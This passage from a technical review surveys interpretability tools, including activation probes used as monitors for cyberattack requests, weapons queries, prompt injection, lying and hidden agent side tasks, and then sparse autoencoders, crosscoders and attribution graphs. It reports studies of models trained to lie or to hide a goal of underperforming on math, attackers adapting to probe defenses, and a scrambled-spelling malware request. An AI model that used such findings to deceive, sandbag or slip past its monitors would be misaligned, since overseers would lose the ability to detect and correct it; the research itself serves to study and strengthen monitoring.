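- *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains probes on synthetic conversations and tests them on real ones. They averaged above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language models doing the same job.
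- *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) finds that probes on layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B outperformed much larger language models at recognizing harmful prompts.

Google DeepMind has since used probes in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read one fixed layer near the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores produced fewer errors than using either method alone.

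The main weakness Kramár and colleagues found had to do with tokens, not layers. A standard linear probe averages its score over the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j.$$

A few harmful tokens in a very long prompt barely move this average. The team got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* is more optimistic and argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output.

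Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that uses a probe to screen all traffic for attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial that ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability. Pairing the probe with an external classifier may explain much of this performance, since on known attacks the two made more independent mistakes than two external classifiers did.

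In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. They then gave AI agents a normal task and a hidden one that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. For the agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the relevant steps than the language model Kimi K3 did.

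That comparison favors the probes somewhat, since the language models could not read the agent's reasoning. Some commercial models also scored poorly because their providers blocked many requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), published a month later, still describes probes alone as less accurate than classifiers based on language models. The difference may be due to the task, since deciding whether a cybersecurity request is legitimate often takes more judgment than spotting a side task nobody asked for.

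Lie detectors can also be much less accurate when a model has learned to lie in training. In *Did you lie*, Alan Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted models but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues did better with a probe on seven of Cooney's models and one of their own, with AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight. But simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

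*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can score 0.998 without identifying the malicious content itself. It treats a probe's success as evidence that the score predicts something, but not that the probe has found an internal cause.

### One layer or several

A multi-layer probe usually joins activations from several layers into one long vector:

$$\psi = [h_{\ell_1};\,h_{\ell_2};\,\ldots;\,h_{\ell_k}].$$

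It then applies the same formula with separate weights for each layer, so it can detect a value that appears at different layers on different prompts without assuming that the value's direction stays the same across layers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on roughly 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Claude's safeguards. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

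Hollinsworth and colleagues found more mixed results. They used six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of each model's depth. Two of their designs trained a separate probe on each layer and averaged the scores, while the other two read all six layers together. On the larger models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the joint designs reached 0.98 and the averaged probes scored 0.89 (linear) and 0.94 (non-linear). The joint designs also read many tokens while the others read only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining layers.

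For prompt injection, the best single layer already scored above 0.93 in every model that Dong and colleagues tested, so additional layers could improve the score only slightly. How much they help seems to depend on the property and the model.

It also depends on whether the probe has learned the right thing. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four kinds of lie that were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC of ordinary linear probes.

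| Kind of lie | 20% of depth | 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer is better for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third. In the last row, both probes score well below chance, which means they usually ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers. The information was still available, since new probes trained on this kind of lie scored 0.94 and 0.95 when they read the model's activations on a follow-up question. The original probes had learned a direction that didn't carry over to this kind of lie, and adding layers wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

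Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, that the choice of prompt used to produce the training activations explained 70.6% of the variation in their deception probes' performance. The best general-purpose probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. At least for deception, the choice of training examples may matter more than the choice of layer.

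### Tracing where a probe's signal comes from

A probe doesn't reveal which computations produced the pattern it reads. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, address this by tracing the signal back through the network. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes it possible to build an attribution graph, normally for the model's next token. Palit and colleagues instead trace the probe's score,

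$$S(h)=\theta\cdot h,$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's direction.

They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each property they found the "belief point", the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most in a single step. This was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. At each property's belief point, they built one graph for the probe and one for the next token, removed different groups of features, and measured the effects.

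| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the score by more than half without changing any next token. Removing those found only in the next token's graph did the reverse. Palit and colleagues conclude that the network uses separable mechanisms to recognize a concept and to produce its output.

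The table supports a weaker version of this claim. The first group consists of features that were missing from the next token's graph, so it isn't surprising that removing them rarely changed that token. They might still affect later words in the response. The features in both graphs also matter a great deal, particularly for truthfulness, where removing them nearly eliminated the score. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on its score. Still, the toxicity result shows that a probe can read something that plays little part in the model's immediate output.

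The traces also show that a signal can originate far from the layer where it becomes prominent. The toxicity score rises most at layer 22, but two features in the first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about someone's intelligence, and the other responds to slurs and strong expletives. A researcher who assumed the network computes toxicity at the belief point would be looking more than twenty layers too late.

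Some of the other features look like shortcuts. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review. One of the main truthfulness features responds to place names, which helps on a dataset with many false statements about capital cities but has little to do with truth in general. A probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed either problem.

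The reasoning score fell below its starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15, so an analyst who checked only layer 10 would have got the wrong impression. Palit and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects the extra computation needed to connect several facts, but they didn't test this directly.

All of these findings depend on the transcoder, because a trace can't include a feature that the transcoder missed or merged with another. The method also isn't purely per-layer, since explaining the probe, which reads a single layer, required a model of all the layers.

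### Sparse autoencoders, one layer at a time

Probes can only find properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It encodes a stream vector $h$ as a list of non-negative numbers $f$, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the entries of $f$, which researchers call latents, give the amount of each. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which compares SAEs with probes across the layers of a small model, gives the training objective as

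$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the entries of $f$, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser description.

SAEs have been disappointing as detectors. Researchers typically train a linear probe on the latents instead of the raw activations, hoping that latents with clearer meanings will make a better probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trains probes on the latents at the last token and also on each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looks for difficult conditions in which SAEs might help, such as data that differs from the training set. Some early results favored SAEs, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared them with stronger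 ordinary probes. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE latents performed about as well as raw activations at detecting lies.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, since it tests them on properties that someone has already named and labelled, while their purpose is to find features nobody thought to look for. But Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the network's own features.

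Computations that spread across layers cause further problems, the simplest of which is duplication. If a feature enters the residual stream at layer 4 and stays there until layer 24, an analyst with an SAE for every layer may find it 21 times. Latent numbers in one SAE are unrelated to those in another, so the analyst has to work out that, for example, latent 812 at layer 6 and latent 4,071 at layer 7 are the same feature. The match may not be one to one, because an SAE can split one feature into several latents.

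Half-built features are a subtler problem. Take the question detector from earlier, in which layer 4 adds $0.6v$ and layer 6 adds $0.4v$. Suppose an SAE has a latent for exactly this direction, $v$ has length 1, and no other feature interferes. If the stream contains $v$ with strength $s$, the best value for the latent minimizes $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives

$$f=\max\left(0,\;s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

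With $\lambda=1$, the latent is 0.1 after layer 5, where $s=0.6$, and 0.5 after layer 6, where $s=1$. The feature seems to become five times as strong, but it has grown by only two thirds. With $\lambda=1.2$, the latent is zero after layer 5, as if the network hadn't started building the feature.

The SAE may not learn the partly computed feature at all. Having a latent for $v$ lowers the training objective by $(s-\lambda/2)^2$ on each example where the feature is present. With $\lambda=1$, the reduction is 0.01 after layer 5 and 0.25 after layer 6. Because the reduction is 25 times smaller at the earlier layer, an SAE with a limited number of latents will probably use them for other features. Newer SAEs shrink their latents less, but any method that zeroes out weak signals can miss a partly computed feature.

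Finally, an SAE doesn't explain how the network computed a feature. It describes the stream at one point, so it can't show whether the question detector's layer 6 part worked in parallel with its layer 4 part or built on that part's result. Crosscoders are meant to reduce the duplication by fitting one dictionary to several layers, and transcoders model what an MLP computes instead of what the stream contains.

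### When detection is enough

Defenders of per-layer tools can accept most of this and reply that many tasks don't require an account of the computation. A company that wants to stop an attack needs to know that one is under way, and it matters little which layer the evidence came from. Dong and colleagues built a defense that inserts a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe's score is high. On difficult tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The defense worked even though no one had traced how either model recognizes an attack.

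They can also point out that a sweep handles the timing problem with little computation, and that even a probe on every layer takes almost none compared with a second language model. Neither method requires the researcher to decide which features at different layers are the same. If the network changes how it represents something partway through, a tool built on shared features might merge two things that should stay separate, while per-layer tools fit each layer as it is.

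Single-layer readings are also easier to check. People who disagree about a probe can test it on new labelled examples, but they may not agree on what evidence would settle a dispute about a circuit.

This advantage depends on correct labels, and in the most important cases nobody may be sure what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues faced this problem with a model trained to hide a goal of underperforming at math. Their probe scored only 0.63 on the model's denials, which could have meant that the probe had failed or that the model didn't believe it had the goal. They used other tools and further experiments to find out. When they included an example of the hidden behavior in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93, which suggests that the probe had been working and that the model had not connected the question with its own behavior.

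## The case for features shared across layers

Separate SAEs for each layer can find the same feature many times, and some researchers would rather avoid these duplicates. They argue that an analysis should list a feature once if several layers build it together, or if one layer writes it and later layers carry it along.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit. Two features are in the residual stream by layer $L$. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three remain at layer $L+4$. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 latents to describe this: five for each of the first two features and three for the third. Most of the links between these latents would show only that a feature persists from one layer to the next. A dictionary shared across the layers would need three latents, with links from the first two to the third.

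An analyst could also train per-layer SAEs and then group the matching latents. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, partly because SAE training is random enough that two SAEs may divide up the same information differently. Grouping also can't recover a feature that was too weak at each layer for any of the SAEs to learn.

### From transcoders to cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse model that predicts an MLP's output from its input, standing in for the MLP itself. The standard kind covers one layer. If $x^\ell$ is the stream vector that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, the transcoder computes

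$$a^\ell=\sigma\!\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell+b^\ell_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat y^\ell=W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,a^\ell+b^\ell_{\text{dec}}.$$

Most entries of $a^\ell$ are zero. Researchers usually call the entries of $a^\ell$ "features", although they call the equivalent entries in an SAE "latents". The formula has the same form as an SAE's, but the target is $y^\ell$, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream.

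This makes connections between features easier to trace. Suppose feature $i$ writes along direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer reads along direction $e_j$. According to a result by Dunefsky and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only the activation $a_i$ depends on the prompt. If $d_i\cdot e_j$ is 0.3 and feature $i$ has an activation of 2, it adds 0.6 to the input of feature $j$. With SAEs, the path from one latent to the next runs through the MLP's non-linear function, so the strength of the connection varies with the prompt.

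It's less clear whether transcoders are as accurate as SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. But the Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs, found transcoders strictly worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues point out that both teams named uneven tuning as a possible problem.

Per-layer transcoders also repeat features. In the question detector from earlier sections, layers 4 and 6 each write part of the feature, so the analyst would probably find a question feature in both.

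A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of several layers at once. Let $h^\ell$ be the stream after layer $\ell$. The crosscoder adds up readings from every layer to get a single list of latents, then uses that list to rebuild every layer:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{\ell}W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,h^\ell+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat h^\ell=W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^\ell_{\text{dec}}.$$

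Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell\lVert h^\ell-\hat h^\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_\ell\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert,$$

where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes at layer $\ell$. The second term penalizes a latent in proportion to the total length of these directions, so a latent that writes to ten layers costs more than one that writes to a single layer at the same strength.

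Each crosscoder latent has its own direction at each layer, so a crosscoder treats something as one feature if it is active on the same examples throughout, even if its direction changes. This partly addresses the concern that a network may change how it represents something partway through. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents' directions were far more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially.

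The crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which suggests that the layers hold a lot of redundant information. But at large budgets, it needed about twice as much training computation as the SAEs did to reach the same loss.

A crosscoder of this kind can use layer 17 to help rebuild layer 3. That is fine for cataloguing features but not for explaining how the network computes them, since layer 17 runs after layer 3. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the tool that Palit and colleagues used to trace probes, avoids this problem because its features never write to a layer before the one they read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the equations as

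$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell\right),\qquad \hat y^m=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}W^{\ell\to m}_{\text{dec}}\,a^\ell.$$

JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The prediction for the MLP in layer $m$ uses features that read at layer $m$ or any earlier layer. As with the other dictionaries, training minimizes the total prediction error plus a penalty on active features.

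A CLT could describe the question detector with one feature that reads the stream at layer 4 and writes $0.6v$ to that layer's MLP output and $0.4v$ to layer 6's. This works only if the information the feature needs has arrived by layer 4. If layer 6 relies on something an attention head brings in at layer 5, the CLT needs a second feature that reads later.

These extra connections mean that CLTs take a lot of compute to train. In a model with $n$ layers, a CLT has about $n/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

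### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Substituting a CLT for all of a network's MLPs gives a replacement model, which computes its next token mostly from features that people can try to interpret. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence. Still, a model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor guide to it. The mismatch arises partly because small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers.

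For a single prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model with two corrections. The first adds a constant, called an error node, at each layer and token position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the CLT's prediction. The second holds the attention patterns, which determine how much each position copies from the others, at their values from the original run. It does the same for the numbers by which the network rescales its vectors.

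The local model now gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It is built to do so however inaccurate the CLT is, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The local model is useful because every direct effect of one feature on another is now linear, which lets the analyst calculate it exactly.

An attribution graph is a map of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. For a source feature $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$, the strength of the edge is

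$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{m=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\left(d_s^{\,m}\right)^{\!\top}J_m\,e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\,m}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $m$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_m$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry information from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. The sum combines everything that $s$ writes before $t$ reads. In the question detector, a layer 8 feature that reads along $v$ would have one incoming edge of strength 1.0, whereas with per-layer transcoders it would have two, of strengths 0.6 and 0.4.

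Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then group related features by hand. For instance, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts might become one box in the diagram.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves them unexplained. Suppose a prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to that name, which is the interesting part. It is like an execution trace that records where data went but not the tests that sent it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in Anthropic's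 Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, introduces a method that explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs. The paper calls this a significant improvement but says that many questions about attention remain open.

Error nodes leave another gap, because the graph doesn't show where they come from. When the team tried a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

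### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

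The graph shows two paths. On one, the token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. On the other, the word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that push the model to name a capital. Both paths lead to a group of features that raise the probability of the token "Austin". The team also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

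Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features active. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

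The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

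Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the team had to choose a layer where the edit would stop, and they held the MLP outputs before that point at their edited values. Effects on features within that range agree with the graph automatically, so the team relies most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

The Dallas prompt is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check on the 18-layer model by deleting features and measuring the effects on later ones. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

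### What sharing adds to the graphs

Attribution graphs can be built from per-layer transcoders as well as from a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues published examples of both kinds, using the same total number of features for each (10 million for the 18-layer model).

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

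The two scores come from one prompt and the path lengths from another, so the direction of the differences matters more than the exact figures. The CLT also did better on average over a larger set of prompts, and the team reports that switching to it improved the scores more than any other change to the method.

Path length is the average number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, measures how much of the influence on the output an analyst can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

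The CLT is barely ahead on completeness, so its individual steps are hardly better explained. Its large lead on the replacement score probably comes from having fewer steps. If errors account for a fifth of the input at each step, an analyst can trace $0.8^2=64\%$ of the influence through two steps but only $0.8^4=41\%$ through four. Raising each completeness score in the table to the power of the matching path length gives $0.80^{2.3}$, about 0.60, and $0.78^{3.7}$, about 0.40, which are close to the reported replacement scores. This is a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

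Much of the shortening comes from features that reactivate in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT replaces them all with features that read at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and prevents the path from breaking when one transcoder in the chain misses the feature. The benefit is real only if the seven features were repeats, because a CLT can also skip steps that the network performs.

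A CLT also takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because it has extra decoder parameters. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using equal training compute, the CLT did better on some measures and about as well on others. They concede that groups that find per-layer transcoders easier to build could still get interesting results with them.

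### Open versions and other models

Anthropic did not release its training code, but others have since built their own. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for training CLTs and drawing the graphs. They used it to train a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Storage was almost as much of an obstacle as computation. The training data, which were the network's activations on 300 million tokens, would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about four.

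On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both are higher than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts were different. The results show that an academic group can reproduce the method on small models. They don't show whether sharing features across layers helps, because Draye and colleagues report no corresponding scores for per-layer transcoders.

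Researchers have also begun to use CLTs to test specific hypotheses. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites work by Hanna and Ameisen on whether language models plan rhymes in advance. A feature counts as a plan only if it predicts the rhyming word before the model writes it and affects which word the model writes.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) directly compares per-layer transcoders with CLTs on another model, CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP's image network treats each patch of a picture as a token and adds one summary token, which it uses to classify the picture. The team replaced different sets of MLPs in a 12-layer version with each kind of transcoder and measured how often the network still classified images correctly. In each pair below, the first figure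 is for per-layer transcoders and the second is for CLTs.

| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| All layers, summary token only | 61.4% / 61.7% | 43.2% / 43.4% | 80.5% / 80.9% |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 61.1% / 62.1% | 43.0% / 43.1% | 80.0% / 80.4% |
| All layers, all tokens | 53.9% / 51.1% | 39.5% / 39.1% | 70.1% / 68.9% |

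CLTs did slightly better in the easier conditions. Replacing MLPs only at the summary token is a mild test, since the real MLPs still process every patch. In the hardest condition, where errors can build up through all 12 layers, the CLTs did slightly worse on all three datasets. Sharing features therefore didn't make the replacement more accurate here.

The team also measured how much of each predicted MLP output came from features at each layer. Most of it came from features that read at the same layer for the patches, but from features at many layers for the summary token. So even within one network, a shared dictionary may capture much more cross-layer structure at some token positions than at others.

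### How many layers a crosscoder latent depends on

A dictionary trained on several layers doesn't necessarily learn features that span them. *fmxcoders*, a May 2026 paper by Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, tests this for crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four language models.

Earlier studies looked at the crosscoder's weights. If a latent writes directions of similar length at all eight layers, it seems to represent something that all eight share. Demou's team instead removed one layer from the crosscoder's input at a time and measured how much the latent's activation changed. Let $S_i^\ell$ be the average change in latent $i$ when layer $\ell$ is missing, as a fraction of its normal activation. The latent's functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one:

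$$c_i=\frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

It equals 1 if the latent depends on a single layer, and the number of layers if the latent depends on all of them equally.

For example, a crosscoder might cover four layers and have a latent whose activation is normally 10. Removing the first layer lowers the activation to 2, removing the second lowers it to 8, and removing the third or fourth lowers it to 9. The relative changes are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the coherence is $1.2/0.8=1.5$. If removing any one layer lowered the activation to 7, all four relative changes would be 0.3 and the coherence would be $1.2/0.3=4$.

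The same formula works for the lengths of the directions that a latent writes. If the first latent writes directions of length 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, its coherence by weights is 3.8, although its activation depends mostly on one layer.

The team found this mismatch in Pythia-410M, where the average latent of a standard crosscoder scored above 7 out of 8 by its weights but only about 2 by its activation. Plots of weights across layers, which Lindsey and colleagues also used, are therefore poor evidence that a latent draws on many layers.

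The two measures can differ because these weights describe what a latent writes, while its activation depends on what it reads. If a feature enters the stream early and stays there, a latent can detect it at one layer and still help rebuild all eight layers, which seems a reasonable way to represent a persistent feature. Every CLT feature reads at one layer by design, so it would also have a functional coherence of 1. Low coherence is more worrying if the aim is to find features that several layers build together, as crosscoders were supposed to do.

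### Factorization and masking

*fmxcoders* traces the low coherence to two causes and proposes a remedy for each. The first cause is that a standard crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for every layer, with nothing to link a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another. The remedy is to build all the weights from shared parts. The encoder weight that connects coordinate $j$ of the stream at layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ becomes

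$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\mathrm{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell).$$

Here $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices for the coordinate, the latent and the layer, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of their product. The latent uses the same $B_i$ at every layer, so a training step that changes $B_i$ changes the latent's weights at all eight layers. The decoder has the same structure. This structure doesn't make the crosscoder smaller in the main experiments. For Pythia-410M, each $B_i$ has $302\times27=8{,}154$ entries, almost as many as the $8\times1{,}024=8{,}192$ separate encoder weights it replaces.

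The second cause is that training doesn't penalize a latent for relying on one layer. The remedy is to hide layers at random during training by setting each layer's input to zero with 5% probability for each token, while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about a third of tokens. A latent that reads several layers can still respond when one of them is missing, but a latent that reads only the missing layer can't.

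The team tested both remedies on four models. In each cell below, the first number is the average F1 score of the best single latent used as a classifier on six tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a review's sentiment. The second is the reconstruction error, which is comparable only within a row.

| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorization | Factorization and masking |
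|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 / 0.53 | 67.6 / 0.64 | 78.3 / 0.32 | 73.5 / 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 / 0.03 | 47.4 / 0.05 | 74.3 / 0.03 | 68.1 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 / 0.22 | 47.0 / 0.31 | 78.4 / 0.22 | 71.2 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 / 1.58 | 51.2 / 3.29 | 81.9 / 2.03 | 73.0 / 2.07 |

On three of the four models, standard crosscoders were much worse classifiers than per-layer SAEs, which is a serious problem for the claim that sharing features helps. Factorization reversed this, raising the F1 score by 11 to 31 points over the standard crosscoder and cutting reconstruction error by roughly 30% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, though, per-layer SAEs still had the lowest error.

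The paper reports that the full method roughly doubles average functional coherence across the four models, but it plots coherence only for Pythia-410M. On that model, factorization alone left coherence at about 2, and adding masking doubled it. Masking lowered the F1 score by 5 to 9 points on every model. Among the masking rates tested on Pythia-410M, F1 was highest with no masking, while coherence peaked at about 4 with the highest rate.

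So the variant with the best classifiers has latents that depend on about two layers, at least in Pythia-410M. This weakens the paper's argument that standard crosscoders perform badly because of low coherence. Linking the weights across layers seems to help for some other reason, perhaps because it makes good latents easier to learn.

The evidence that coherent latents are more meaningful is more encouraging. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities scored 6.9, while one that responded to digits scored 1.0. The team also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent represented a concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. By its judgments, the masked crosscoders had 3 to 13 times as many concept latents as the standard ones. But the test left out the factorized version without masking, so factorization may explain part of the difference, and the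 team acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini isn't always reliable at making this distinction.

High coherence also doesn't show that the network built a feature in several layers. Masking rewards a latent for reading the same information in more than one place, and a latent could do that even if one layer wrote the feature and seven others only carried it.

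## The case for decomposing weights instead of activations

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders can follow a feature across layers, but researchers train both on activations. Olah compares activations to a program's memory and parameters to the program itself. A reverse engineer can learn a lot from watching memory, but the instructions are in the binary. Some researchers argue that interpretability should likewise decompose the weights.

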